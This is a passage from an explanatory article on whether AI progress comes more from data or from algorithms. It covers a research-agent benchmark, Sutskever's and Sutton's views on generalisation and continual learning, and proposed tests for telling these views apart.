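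Peng and colleagues ran each research agent once per task, and validation scores predicted the final ranking poorly. GPT-6-Astra led on Terminal-Bench during validation but scored well below Kimi-K3 on the hidden test. The benchmark is also weak evidence on whether new algorithms beat new data, because the research agents couldn't collect outside data and mostly changed training by adjusting settings such as the learning rate. The results do show that data, training and harness changes can together produce a large improvement within a day, even when many individual attempts achieve nothing.

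### Where the field should invest

Researchers also disagree about which kind of work to fund in the long run. Zhu and Kang write that for high-stakes uses such as science and coding, "researchers must prioritize data quality over algorithmic complexity". *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* makes a broader claim about the whole field. It argues that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the much older Llama 2 and is far better mainly because developers trained it on text suited to the tasks people measure. The post also predicts where a crossed experiment would find the gains: "My money would be very substantially on the datasets". It relies more on experience than on detailed evidence, and the later pretraining grid supports its prediction only at small scale.

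Ilya Sutskever, founder of Safe Superintelligence, attributes the problem to how models learn. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expects 2026 to begin an age of research after five years of scaling. He also predicted that making models 100 times larger would help but would not transform what they can do.

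Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks no fixed dataset can be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls relying on synthetic data "just a big mistake", because "the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic". In his view, an agent will always meet something its developers left out, so it has to keep learning after release. Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build such agents.

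One interviewer objected that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the simulator's mistakes, and asked why the agent couldn't do that itself. He accepts pretraining on as much data as developers like, but objects that learning then stops.

Javed was asked whether the obstacle was practical and said, "it's absolutely an algorithmic gap". If developers update a whole network after each new example, it tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. To fix this, Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new random units for the network to use. They expect this to require training a new model from scratch, so a company couldn't simply add it to its existing agent.

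Sutton, Javed and Sutskever all run companies that depend on their being right, but that is no reason to dismiss their arguments. Their position is also closer to the data-first one than it sounds. The data-first post questions whether experts can write examples for every human skill, and argues that needing so many examples shows that current models lack something essential about learning.

These views differ most clearly in their predictions for tasks nobody collected data for. If the data-first view is right, agents should keep failing at fewer tasks as data collections broaden, even with much the same algorithms. If Sutskever is right, agents will keep needing far more examples than a person to learn each new skill until someone finds a better way to train them. If Sutton is right, even an agent that starts out well will fall behind as its surroundings change unless it learns from its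 own experience.

Researchers could test the first two predictions by excluding a whole field of work from training, enlarging the rest of the dataset, and measuring progress on the excluded field under old and new algorithms. Hu and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence. Their full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 26 points on new tasks of the kind used in its training, but by an average of less than five points in the customer-service domains of τ²-bench, which were not part of that training. This fits Sutskever's complaint, although we can't infer much about the largest models from a small one trained on 400 tasks.

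Sutton's prediction needs a longer test, in which one copy of an agent keeps its weights fixed, another is periodically retrained on recent logs, and a third learns continuously. The test includes the retrained copy because periodic retraining may be good enough. Javed mentions the coding tool Cursor, which updates a model in batches using data from its many users. He thinks this works poorly for someone who wants to teach an agent something specific, since one person's corrections get lost among everyone else's. That is less of a problem for a company with thousands of similar refund requests a day than for one with ten unusual ones.
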